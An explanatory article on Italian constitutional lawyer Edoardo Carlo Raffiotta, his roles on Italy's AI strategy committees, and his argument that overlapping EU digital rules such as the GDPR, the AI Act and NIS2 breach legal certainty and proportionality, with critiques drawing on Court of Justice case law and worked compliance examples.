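# Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta on AI regulation, constitutional principles and Italy's AI law

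## Raffiotta's public roles and the Italian AI strategy

Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta is an Italian constitutional lawyer who teaches public law and artificial intelligence law at the University of Milano-Bicocca. In October 2023 and again in May 2026, the Italian government appointed him to the committee of experts that drafts the national AI strategy. In his academic writing, he argues that the European Union has made too many overlapping digital rules. He calls this over-regulation and considers it both a constitutional and an economic fault.

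### The EU law behind the argument

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them worse for it. It allows the sale of high-risk systems, which are used in ways the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting job applicants. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed these duties. Chatbot providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and the Act imposes almost no duties on most other AI software. General-purpose AI models, which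 can do many kinds of task and are used in many products, have their own rules.

According to a note from the Italian prime minister's office that the software industry association AssoSoftware (2024) has put online, the Act covers the whole supply chain, from providers to distributors, wherever they are based, as long as someone uses the system's output in the EU. It excludes purely military, defence and national security systems, research before a product reaches the market, and private, non-professional use.

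The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, is the EU's data protection law. Anyone who handles personal data needs a legal ground for doing so, such as consent or a contract, and must inform the people concerned and give them access to their data. A company that trains a recruitment system on old CVs therefore has to comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act.

Both laws are EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without a national statute. If an Italian statute conflicts with one, an Italian judge must set the statute aside. The Italian Constitutional Court makes an exception only for the supreme principles of the Constitution and for inviolable rights. The EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights rank above regulations, and the Court of Justice can annul a regulation that violates either. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply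 EU law. Most of its rights can be limited, but under the proportionality test in Article 52(1), a limit must have a basis in law, respect the right's essence, and be necessary for a legitimate aim. A constitutional complaint about EU digital law has to rely mainly on the treaties and the Charter, since a conflict with an ordinary Italian statute would not help the complainant.

### Academic and professional posts

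Raffiotta's University of Milano-Bicocca staff profile, *Raffiotta Edoardo Carlo*, lists him as an associate professor in the Department of Business and Law. He also holds the national qualification to become a full professor of constitutional law. His recent publications include a 2025 *BioLaw Journal* article on what its title calls the "necessary rethinking" of the relationship between regulation and innovation in the EU, and a 2026 book chapter on AI governance between European rules and the worldwide need for technologies to work together. He has also written about AI and gender equality, and about the European Central Bank.

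Raffiotta was a legal consultant to the Italian Data Protection Authority, which enforces the GDPR in Italy. *Edoardo Raffiotta*, a profile on the website of the law firm LCA, dates that work from March 2021 until he joined the strategy committee in October 2023. He has been of counsel at LCA since 2022, which means that he practises with the firm without being a partner. The firm lists his fields as IT and data protection, administrative law, technology and media, and artificial intelligence. Clients in those fields have to comply with the rules he criticises, so the post gives him a professional interest in the subject. It is hard to say how that interest would affect his arguments, because companies may want fewer rules, while lawyers who advise on compliance get more work when there are many.

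Since 5 July 2024, Raffiotta has been a member of a scientific committee that guides and oversees AI training for public employees. The committee is under the Department of Public Administration, in the prime minister's office, and the training runs on Syllabus, a government platform. He is also a founding member of AIRIA, the Association for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence, and coordinates its scientific committee.

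Since December 2021, Raffiotta has also been a fellow of a public law research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, where he works on AI and cybersecurity law. In October 2023, the Milan city council elected him to the city's board of guarantors by a two-thirds majority. Since February 2026, he has advised a parliamentary group on the space economy.

The evidence for most of these posts is a biography on an employer's website. Such biographies usually come from their subjects, but they are good enough for titles and dates. The evidence for the two committee appointments is stronger because government documents record them separately.

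### The committee of 2023

On 6 July 2023, Italy's Interministerial Committee for the Digital Transition, which steers the government's digital policy, decided to revise the country's AI programme for 2022–2024. A prime ministerial decree of 13 October 2023 then set up a group of experts to support Alessio Butti, the undersecretary in charge of technological innovation.

The committee's members met the press in Rome on 9 November 2023. *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a press release the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) issued that day, describes their task as analysing the impact of AI and preparing the country's strategic plan, which the government then expected in early 2024. Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, was one of the thirteen members and coordinated the committee. The others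 included the astrophysicist Viviana Acquaviva, Pope Francis's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Maria Chiara Carrozza, then president of the National Research Council. Raffiotta is the only member the release describes as a professor of law.

The thirteen had help from a technical secretariat of nineteen people, which AgID organised through a *Determinazione direttoriale*, an order of 7 November 2023. Two of the nineteen are listed as *avvocato*, or lawyer. Secretariat members took an active part in the committee's meetings and could make proposals. They kept the minutes, drew up the documents that Butti or the committee asked for, and had until 31 January 2024 to produce the final summary of the committee's work.

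AgID (2024) announced the finished strategy on 22 July 2024, a few days after the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. By then the committee had a fourteenth member, Antonio Teti.

### The strategy for 2024–2026

The English edition of AgID's *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026* opens by describing Italy as strong in AI research but slow to put AI to use. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261 papers. Yet only 15% of its small and medium-sized firms started an AI pilot project that year, and founders had set up just over 350 AI start-ups since 2017, which put the country near the bottom in Europe.

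The committee's proposals cover four areas: research, public administration, business and training. For research, it proposed keeping and attracting scientists, funding basic work and building large AI models in Italy, with results over the medium to long term. Measures for public administration and business were meant to work faster. Public offices, which lack their own specialists, would get guidelines on adopting, buying and developing AI. Small firms would get "facilitators" to help them adopt it, along with laboratories for industrial applications. Training would extend from schoolteachers to doctoral students, with AI taught in every university degree, including the humanities, and at least forty co-funded scholarships a year for each of the five doctoral programmes in AI.

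Two further proposals apply to all four areas. One is a national register of reusable datasets and models, and the other is a Foundation for Artificial Intelligence that would manage the funding and report on progress every year. Each action has a numerical target. The drafters chose to measure only whether actions reach their targets, and left out costs because they thought weighing them would require value judgments that do not belong in the strategy. Readers can therefore check whether an action was carried out, but have little help in judging whether it was worth the money.

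### What the committee wrote on regulation

The committee first discussed regulation in a chapter on risks, where it listed "national over-regulation" alongside inaction, the digital divide and the danger that imported AI systems carry foreign values into Italian society. The passage lists EU laws that already affect AI, including laws on data and its security (the GDPR, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act and the NIS rules on network security) and laws that bind online service providers, such as the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act would add to these. The committee advised Italy against adding more national law and instead recommended guidelines and simple procedures for firms and citizens. It did not call in this passage for the EU to repeal or merge any laws.

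The last chapter concerns regulatory bodies. The AI Act requires every member state to have authorities for supervision, which means making sure that manufacturers and distributors obey the Act, and for notification, which means checking the outside bodies that certify high-risk systems. The committee proposed a single Italian agency for both. The agency would also advise companies, because the Act covers fields where other regulators already work: the Data Protection Authority on privacy, the competition authority AGCM on consumers and digital markets, the communications authority AGCOM on harmful content, and the Bank of Italy and the market regulator Consob on finance. The drafters described the outcome as "an over-regulation complicated by overlapping disciplines and competencies among Authorities", and wanted the new agency to help simplify it. They also insisted that it be independent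 of the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), mainly because the two bodies' functions are highly specialised and very different.

Parliament did not follow the strategy's advice on this point. Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law, names AgID and the cybersecurity agency, ACN, as the AI authorities, although the committee had wanted to keep ACN apart from AI supervision. According to an explanatory report on an implementing decree, available from the think tank Astrid, the decree gives these two agencies all the supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers in the AI Act.

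The chapter is also out of date on the AI Act. It describes three levels of risk (low, medium and high) and cites Articles 56 and 59 for the authorities, although those articles cover other matters in the final Act. A later decree from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, the prime minister's office, mentions an update of the strategy after the Act's approval, but the English edition still refers to "current versions of the regulation", as if the Act were a bill.

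The public record does not show that Raffiotta wrote the strategy's passages warning of "over-regulation" and overlap. He may have, since they echo his academic work and he was the committee's only professor of law. But the strategy has no signed chapters, the secretariat helped prepare the documents, and Raffiotta does not seem to have described his part in the drafting in any interview. The complaint was also common enough by 2024 that someone else could have raised it.

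### The committee of 2026

In February 2026 Butti told the prime minister that the strategy needed an update, and on 6 May he signed a decree setting up a new committee. Law 132/2025 now requires the Interministerial Committee to approve a strategy at least every two years. Under the decree, the new strategy will cover 2026–2028, and the experts must finish their work by 31 January 2027. After that, Butti can call them back with a simple request and give them new subjects and deadlines.

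The committee again has thirteen members, with Greco as coordinator, but only five of them served in 2023: Greco, Benanti, the science communicator Marco Camisani Calzolari, Giuliano Noci of the Politecnico di Milano, and Raffiotta. The prime minister's office and the ministries for business, universities and defence put forward four of the members. Raffiotta is no longer the only law professor, since Emilio Tosi, a lawyer and professor at Raffiotta's university, also has a seat.

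Members receive no fee, attendance payment or reimbursement of expenses. They may hold hearings with companies, researchers, local authorities, trade associations and unions, and may ask outside bodies to provide studies free of charge. The decree allows changes to the membership, including for a potential conflict of interest, but contains no procedure for declaring one.

Article 3 places information about the committee's work under official secrecy. The coordinator, the members and anyone else who attends must not use or disclose, through any channel, what they hear in meetings or the results of the committee's studies. Members also sign a non-disclosure undertaking for the papers they receive. When the new strategy appears, outsiders will therefore be unable to attribute any passage to Raffiotta alone unless he claims it, and the secrecy clause leaves him little room to explain how the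 committee arrived at the text. It is unclear whether the 2023 decree bound the earlier members in the same way. However, AgID's order of November 2023 required a confidentiality undertaking from the secretariat and ruled out email for confidential papers unless the committee had first approved it as secure, so some confidentiality rules applied then too.

Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo*, a wire report of 18 June 2026, reports that Butti told the committee's first meeting he wanted a strategy to turn the opportunities in Law 132/2025 and the AI Act into concrete development, trust and responsible innovation. According to La Provincia Pavese's *Butti*, he summed up his approach to lawmaking at an event on 26 November as "fewer rules, more vision", arguing that rules on technology risk going out of date before they are approved. This is the undersecretary's own preference and isn't evidence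 of what his expert advisers think.

The new national strategy does not appear to have come out by 6 December 2026, eight weeks before the committee's term ends. Two other strategies with easily confused names did. Salerno (2026) reported in *Strategia Cloud Italia 2027-2029* that the Interministerial Committee approved a cloud computing strategy for public administration in mid-November. It aims to reduce dependence on suppliers from outside the EU and to prepare public infrastructure for AI. Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026) covers a strategy on AI in the workplace, from a separate body that monitors how employers adopt the technology.

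## The constitutional argument against overlapping EU rules

Raffiotta first criticised over-regulation in his work on cybersecurity. In *Cybersecurity regulation in the European Union and the issues of constitutional law*, Raffiotta (2022) wrote that cyber-attacks threaten citizens' rights and the stability of states. But he attributed problems in the laws against these attacks to "excessive intervention by public authorities in business activities", and he wanted a better balance between security and constitutional freedom.

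A year later he extended the complaint to EU digital law as a whole. In *Dalla self-regulation alla over-regulation in ambito digitale* ("From self-regulation to over-regulation in the digital field"), Raffiotta (2023) argued that the AI Act, then still a bill, would overlap with the EU's laws on data, security, platforms and other service providers. According to the abstract, companies would struggle to coordinate their duties under all these laws, and European firms could become less competitive. One of his headings calls over-regulation a "(strange) attempt" by the EU to gain a role in technology.

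Raffiotta (2025) makes the argument most fully in *Shaping Europe's Digital Future Through a Change of Perspective*, a peer-reviewed article in the *BioLaw Journal* that went online in December 2025, seven months before the Digital Omnibus took effect. The diagnosis is much the same as in 2023, but the abstract adds fragmented authorities and a loss of legal certainty to the list of problems and proposes the Charter as a remedy. The earlier article already had a section on public law, so he may have developed his position more than he changed it.

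### From too many rules to a constitutional fault

Raffiotta starts from the premise that several laws often govern a single process. A hospital that installs AI software to read scans may have to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act, the medical devices regulation and cybersecurity law, each with its own definitions and procedures. In his view, the hospital's duty becomes "structurally indeterminate" because nobody can work out in advance what all the laws together require. The hospital finds out later, in its dealings with the authorities, so the law no longer guides conduct and becomes what he calls an "ex post bargaining space".

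Overlapping rules raise a constitutional problem because legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions. Raffiotta adds that the overlap also harms fundamental rights, since they presuppose limits that people can know beforehand.

The argument is weaker than it looks for many kinds of overlap. If two laws each require a risk assessment, a hospital has to do expensive and possibly pointless extra work, but it still knows what it has to do. Legal certainty only suffers when two laws conflict, use the same concept in different ways, or leave it unclear which of them applies. Raffiotta's examples include both duplication and real uncertainty, and he tends to count them all against legal certainty. He also gives no example of a company bargaining with an authority over what a rule means.

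Duplication fits better under Raffiotta's argument about proportionality. Lawyers normally apply the test in Article 52(1) of the Charter to one measure at a time. He objects that several measures can each pass the test but together be excessive for a company subject to all of them. Suppose that five laws each require two weeks of work a year from a small firm. Each requirement may be proportionate to what that law achieves, but a court that reviews the laws separately will never consider the combined burden of ten weeks.

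This is probably Raffiotta's best point, but it is hard to turn into a lawsuit. The Court of Justice rules on the validity of a particular act, and it isn't clear which of the five laws the Court should annul. The most recent one may be no worse than the others. The right at stake will usually be the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the Charter protects rather weakly. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court held that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways in the public interest. Raffiotta cites no judgment in which a court added up the burdens of separate laws, and he doesn't say what total would be too large.

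The argument works better as advice to lawmakers. Raffiotta notes that the European Commission's own guidelines on lawmaking already include measuring cumulative effects. He wants every new digital proposal to undergo a "coherence test", with a public table of its overlaps with existing law and the clauses that resolve them. Some burdensome duties would also expire, or come up for review, after a set time. These changes need no new constitutional doctrine, and they would bring the ten weeks to the attention of lawmakers, who can do something about them.

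His remaining objection concerns accountability. Every member state has its own data protection authority, and Germany has a federal one and sixteen regional ones. The AI Act adds national authorities, an AI Office in the Commission and three advisory bodies. Each is responsible for its own law, but none is accountable for contradictions between the laws, which Raffiotta calls "polycentric irresponsibility". Member states also apply EU law at different speeds and in different ways, so a company operating in several countries may get different answers to the same question. He thinks this unclear division of responsibility makes it harder for courts to review what the authorities do.

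Raffiotta overstates the point when he writes that relations between authorities depend on soft coordination. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to consider whether a company had broken the GDPR, but required it to consult the data protection authorities and not to contradict their decisions. That rule is binding, although it covers only one of the many areas where regimes overlap. The case also shows that overlapping powers can help, because one authority can act when another is slow, and Raffiotta himself complains that the GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases has been slow.

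### Balancing rights under the Charter

Raffiotta's main remedy is to interpret all digital regulation in light of the Charter. This means considering privacy and data protection (Articles 7 and 8) alongside freedom of expression and information (Article 11) and the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), without ranking any of them first in advance. In support, he cites recital 4 in the GDPR's preamble, which describes data protection as a non-absolute right that must be balanced against others.

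Authorities would have to explain in their guidelines and decisions how they had weighed these rights. They would also have to point out any less restrictive technical solution that protects people equally well. Raffiotta mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to prevent anyone from identifying individuals. When several interpretations respect rights equally, he wants authorities to prefer the one that makes it easier to use such techniques or reuse data securely. He would also add the words "innovation" and "economic growth" to the GDPR, which he says contains neither.

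Raffiotta rejects the idea of data protection as a "meta-right" that always prevails, but he also rejects pushing privacy and non-discrimination aside for the sake of competitiveness. The duty to give reasons seems hard to object to. Some balancing of this kind already happens under the GDPR, which lets companies use personal data without consent for a legitimate interest unless the individual's interests or rights outweigh it.

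Raffiotta's remedy is in tension with his complaint that companies learn what the law requires only after the event. He insists on balancing case by case, and suggests that providers and platforms do the balancing themselves while authorities check it afterwards. A company with a new product would still have to wait to learn whether the authority agreed. He also wants to abolish automatic measures of risk, such as the AI Act's computing-power threshold for general-purpose AI models. The threshold may be a poor measure of danger, but a company can tell which side of it a model falls on. Published reasons would make the system more predictable as decisions accumulated, though probably never as predictable as a fixed rule.

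### What the Court's judgments support

In Raffiotta's reading, the Court of Justice does balance privacy against other rights, but has so far leaned towards privacy. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecom companies store data about everyone's communications, such as who called whom and when. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it confirmed strict limits on storing such data and on real-time access to it. Raffiotta says the Court started "for historical reasons" from a heightened protection of private life. He takes its reference to freedom of expression in the second case as a sign that several rights count online.

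These judgments have little bearing on the balance he cares about, because they weigh privacy against the state's interest in fighting crime and protecting national security. The freedom to conduct a business is not the main issue in either. In *La Quadrature du Net*, freedom of expression is also a reason to protect privacy, since people who know their data is being stored may communicate less freely. The reference to Article 11 therefore shows that mass storage threatens both rights, not that expression limits privacy.

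*Google Spain* (2014) is more relevant. The Court held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results of a search for their name. Raffiotta reads the judgment as a balance between the individual and the public's interest in information, with the result depending on context. That is partly right, since the Court allowed for exceptions, such as for people with a role in public life. But it also ranked the interests in advance, saying that the individual's rights override, "as a rule", both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information. Raffiotta comes closer to the judgment in a footnote, where he cites it as clear evidence that the EU prefers personal freedoms to economic ones.

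The article does not discuss *Scarlet Extended* (2011), which could have helped his argument. A Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for copyright infringement. The Court of Justice found that such an order would not strike a fair balance, partly because a permanent and costly filtering system would seriously infringe the provider's freedom to conduct its business under Article 16. But the customers' data protection also weighed against the order, so even this case would not show a business interest overriding privacy.

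The judgments therefore support Raffiotta's claim that data protection has limits and that the Court weighs it against other interests, but not a balance in which all four rights start with equal weight. He may be right that the Charter's text allows such a balance, but the Court would have to depart from *Google Spain* to adopt it.

### Fewer authorities and a stronger Commission

Raffiotta's institutional proposals go further than his method of interpretation. He wants fewer digital authorities, at both national and EU level, and better coordination among those that remain. He would strengthen the powers of governments, which usually appoint the authorities, by encouraging dialogue between member states and the EU. He also wants the Commission to be the sole interpreter of digital rules at EU level, because courts are too slow to settle questions while the technology changes.

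That last proposal would take a task from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issues guidelines and settles their disputes. Raffiotta argues that the task belongs to the Commission as guardian of the EU treaties. The Commission oversees the application of EU law, can take member states to court, and can adopt implementing acts that specify how to apply a rule. He also wants it to make more use of delegated acts, which let it update technical annexes without reopening the whole law.

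Raffiotta never discusses Article 8(3) of the Charter, although it bears directly on these plans. The article requires an independent authority to check compliance with the rules on personal data, and an ordinary EU law cannot remove this requirement.

Article 8(3) requires independence but does not set a number of authorities, so governments could reduce the number as long as they protected that independence in the process. When Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority in 2012, it ended the commissioner's term early. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice found that ending the term early violated EU law, because an official who can lose office in a reorganisation has a reason to please the government.

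Giving governments more power is riskier, and Raffiotta is vague about what the power would be. More influence over appointments, or regular talks about how to apply the law, could be acceptable, but a power to supervise decisions would not be. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court ruled against a system in which the German states supervised the authorities responsible for data protection in the private sector. The risk of political influence was enough, without proof that Germany had misused the system.

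The plan to make the Commission the sole interpreter of the GDPR has much the same problem. The Commission is a political body that proposes laws, promotes industry and negotiates trade agreements, and it might well favour a reading of the GDPR that serves those aims. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that a Commission decision on data transfers to the United States could not stop national authorities from examining complaints independently. If the Commission's interpretations bound those authorities in every case, their independence would mean very little. Non-binding guidance would avoid the conflict, but it would not make the Commission the sole interpreter in any strong sense.

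Article 8(3) of the Charter covers only personal data, so Raffiotta's plan could work better for parts of the AI Act, platform law and cybersecurity. The Commission already enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models and supervises the largest online platforms. But many of the overlaps that worry him involve the GDPR, where the Charter limits his plan.

His proposal for more judicial review has no such difficulty, because an independent authority can still be subject to the courts. Raffiotta wants companies to be able to challenge the board's decisions directly before the Court of Justice. In 2022 the EU's General Court refused to hear such a challenge from WhatsApp because it found that the decision did not directly concern the company. WhatsApp's appeal was still pending when Raffiotta wrote. He also asks for majority voting, but under the GDPR the board already decides by simple majority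 in most cases, and binding decisions in disputes initially require a two-thirds majority.

By July 2026, Raffiotta had also raised the issue of the EU's democratic legitimacy. Sarda News' *Sovranità digitale senza Costituzione europea?* (2026), which reproduces an Adnkronos agency report, covers a conference where he questioned whether "European digital sovereignty" makes sense. He pointed out that the EU lacks a full constitutional structure, a common defence and a democratic process comparable to that of a state. The headline quotes him as warning against using regulation to decide matters that need democratic legitimacy. This concern is hard to reconcile with his wish to give the Commission more say over what the rules mean, because Parliament and the governments can block a delegated act but have no similar veto over an interpretation.

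### Where other constitutional scholars disagree

Few of the other scholars dispute that the rules overlap. Iannuzzi (2025), in *L'AI Act nell'ecosistema normativo europeo in tema di digitale*, also insists that the AI Act is part of a larger system of digital rules. They disagree about whether that system has a constitutional order. Raffiotta sees an accumulation of rules without a coherent "constitutional grammar". Patroni Griffi (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e costituzionalismo*, by contrast, credits Europe with trying to subject technological power to a "public-law grammar" of controls and guarantees. He contrasts this with the United States, where regulation is absent or fragmented and private companies have become something like digital states. His *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* (2026) describes the path from the EU's earlier digital laws to the AI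 Act as "applied constitutionalism".

Patroni Griffi and Raffiotta disagree partly because they compare Europe with different things. Patroni Griffi compares it with a country with fewer controls, while Raffiotta mostly measures the EU against its own promises of certainty and proportionality, so both could be right. Raffiotta also calls the European strategy a laboratory of constitutional innovation, and Patroni Griffi acknowledges its difficulties. They disagree more sharply about the present body of law. Patroni Griffi thinks it is already a good basis for reconciling innovation with rights, but Raffiotta thinks it has reached the point where adding to it does more harm than good.

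Oreste Pollicino, a constitutional lawyer at Bocconi University, begins with the power of technology companies. In *Asimmetrie valoriali transatlantiche tra self-regulation, hard law e co-regolazione*, Pollicino (2023) first asks what private digital power consists of and why it matters to constitutional law. The article appeared in the same journal issue as Raffiotta's first article on over-regulation. In *Regolazione e innovazione tecnologica nell'"ordinamento della rete"*, Pollicino (2025) analyses digital regulation in terms of the limitation and separation of powers. He has also asked whether the AI Act passes a constitutional test, so he does not simply defend the legislation.

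This is mostly a difference of emphasis. Whether people focus on regulation's power to restrain companies or on its costs depends on whether they think first of a global platform or a small software firm. Raffiotta accepts that large platforms control access to markets and public debate, but he argues that complicated rules strengthen them because they can afford the lawyers and smaller competitors can't. If he is right, simpler rules could also address Pollicino's concern, provided they did not weaken the platforms' duties.

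The conflict with Toscano is harder to resolve. Toscano argued in 2025 that the AI Act's risk-based approach protects dignity and equality too weakly. A system can fall outside the high-risk list and still treat people unfairly. Raffiotta also dislikes fixed categories, but he worries that they cover systems that are not dangerous in practice. He wants to move a system to a lower category when new safety measures justify it. Both could accept a closer look at how people use a system, but they would probably disagree about what should happen when the evidence is unclear.

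Toscano's objection also reveals a gap in Raffiotta's balancing. He centres it on four Charter articles, which don't include human dignity (Article 1) or non-discrimination (Article 21). He mentions both values elsewhere, but doesn't explain how to weigh them against the others. Dignity is especially hard to balance, because the Charter calls it inviolable and its official explanations say that no other right may be used to harm it. An authority therefore can't accept some loss of dignity in return for more economic freedom, even if it explains its reasons openly.

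Carlo Casonato, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Trento, derives new rights in relation to AI from the Italian Constitution. Raffiotta cites Casonato's work on a right to a human decision without objecting to it. But their approaches could conflict, because if every member state derived AI rights from its own constitution, companies would face more of the national variation that Raffiotta wants to reduce. The AI Act would also take precedence over a conflicting Italian right, unless that right came under the Constitutional Court's narrow exception. Raffiotta's reliance on the Charter avoids that problem, since its rights apply throughout the EU, but it leaves less room for protections that only one country's constitution provides.

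## The examples and figures behind the argument

Raffiotta supports his claim of over-regulation with several cases in which two or more EU laws cover the same event. He describes most of them in a few lines, so working through one in full makes the extent of the duplication clearer.

### One data leak under three laws

Suppose that in late 2028, when the AI Act's postponed duties will apply, an Italian public hospital starts using a new AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. A few months later, an attacker exploits a flaw in the system and copies thousands of patient records.

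The hospital needs two assessments before it switches the system on. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out how the hospital will use patients' data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covers the groups of people the system could harm, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. After the leak, the hospital also has duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers most larger hospitals. If the rules stay as they were at the end of 2026, the full list looks like this:

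| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | Hospital | Kept by the hospital, which consults the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Before using the data |
| FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) | Hospital | Market surveillance authority, which receives the results | Before first use |
| Early warning (NIS2, Article 23) | Hospital | Cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours |
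| Incident notification (NIS2, Article 23) | Hospital | Same | 72 hours |
| Final report (NIS2, Article 23) | Hospital | Same | One month after the notification |
| Breach notification (GDPR, Article 33) | Hospital | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
| Notice to patients (GDPR, Article 34) | Hospital | Patients, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| Notice of a serious incident (AI Act, Article 26) | Hospital | The system's provider, then the market surveillance authority | Immediately |
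| Report of a serious incident (AI Act, Article 73) | Provider | Market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days at most |

Raffiotta is right that the hospital has to report one attack several times. Of the two notices due within 72 hours, one helps security experts contain the attack and the other lets the data protection authority judge the harm to patients. But they contain many of the same facts, and the hospital has to write both while still dealing with the attack. The Centre for European Reform (2025) also thinks that "one-stop shop" reporting could cut firms' costs. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for such notices, in a bill separate from the one that amended the AI Act.

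His account of the AI Act is less accurate. He writes that the data controller, here the hospital, would also have to notify the market surveillance authority because the GDPR's reporting duty is "equivalent" to the one in Article 73. But Article 73 applies to the provider, the company that supplies the system. The hospital may still have to contact that authority, because Article 26 requires users of high-risk systems to inform it of any serious incident they identify. So there is a third notice, but it comes from Article 26, which requires much less of the hospital than Article 73 requires of the provider.

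A data leak isn't always a serious incident either. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The leak in this example could count as a rights breach because a flaw in the AI system exposed the records. If the attacker had copied them from a database unconnected to the system, the AI Act would require no report. When providers of listed high-risk systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73(9) limits their reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Raffiotta, by contrast, uses equivalence to extend the reporting duty to someone else.

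The two assessments overlap less than the notices do. Under Article 27(4), if the DPIA already meets part of the FRIA requirement, the hospital's FRIA only has to add what is missing. Raffiotta acknowledges this but objects that public bodies must still enter a summary of each assessment in the EU's database of high-risk systems. That is a fair objection, though the extra paperwork is small. The FRIA requirement is also narrow, applying mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A hospital doesn't need one for software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, such as most programs that read scans.

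### Cookies, medical devices and platforms

Cookies are a better example of real uncertainty. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, while the GDPR governs what happens to any personal data afterwards. According to European Data Protection Board guidelines that Raffiotta quotes, a marketing operation may fall under both laws or only one of them, and national rules may add conditions. The Commission proposed replacing the directive in 2017 but withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

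Raffiotta weakens the example by citing French fines against large companies as evidence that the rules are too complicated. In January 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because they made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. The rule they broke is easy to understand, and they had a reason to break it, since they earn more when users accept cookies.

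Raffiotta objects that the AI Act ignores the four risk classes in the medical devices regulation. It treats AI in any device that needs an outside assessment as high-risk, whether or not the AI is dangerous. However, the need for an outside assessment depends largely on the device's class, so AI in most devices in the lowest class isn't treated as high-risk. The Act also lets manufacturers combine the documents for both laws and undergo a single assessment. His point still holds for the upper three classes, which the Act treats alike.

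His two examples about online platforms involve less duplication. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess the risks of their services, and the AI Act requires risk assessments for some of the AI they build in. But under the AI Act's preamble, a platform that has met the first duty is presumed to have met the second for a model embedded in its service, unless the model creates significant new risks. He also notes that the AI Act's labelling rules cover content from a platform's own AI tools, while the Digital Services Act may require labels on content from other companies' tools. One labelling system could probably handle both.

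### The compute threshold

Raffiotta also accuses the EU of overreach, meaning rules that go beyond a law's original purpose. His main example is the AI Act's treatment of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for such models. The Council and Parliament added those rules later. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's provider must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

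Engineers often estimate training operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text used to train it. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to calculate the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. The second model is only 20% larger and may be no more dangerous. The calculation is also the same whether the developer intends the model for medical research or advertising.

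The threshold can also miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, competed with leading models of its time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

Raffiotta would drop the threshold and regulate only uses, but some abilities are dangerous before anyone has chosen a use. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software has that ability whether a company sells it as a coding assistant or a tutor, and a rule that applies only after a harmful use may come too late. A commentary in Fortune (2025) defends the tests on these grounds, citing cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. It also argues that companies of this size can afford the tests, and that the leading ones had already made similar promises at the AI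 summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

The presumption is also less automatic than Raffiotta suggests. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size, although the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, which deals with cases like DeepSeek-V3. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a tool Raffiotta favours. Training compute is a crude measure, but it seems a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first.

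### Where the economic figures come from

Raffiotta writes that compliance can cost small and medium-sized firms in Europe up to 12% of revenue, compared with 5% in the United States. He gives no footnote for this comparison, and its origin is unclear. He also doesn't say which rules it covers, or whether the 5% is a maximum like the 12% or an average, so it is weak evidence.

A transatlantic survey by The App Association, a trade group, found a smaller gap. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reports that nearly 60% of small European technology companies blamed regulation for delays in product development, against 44% of small American ones. The survey recorded the companies' own explanations for their delays and did not test whether regulation caused them.

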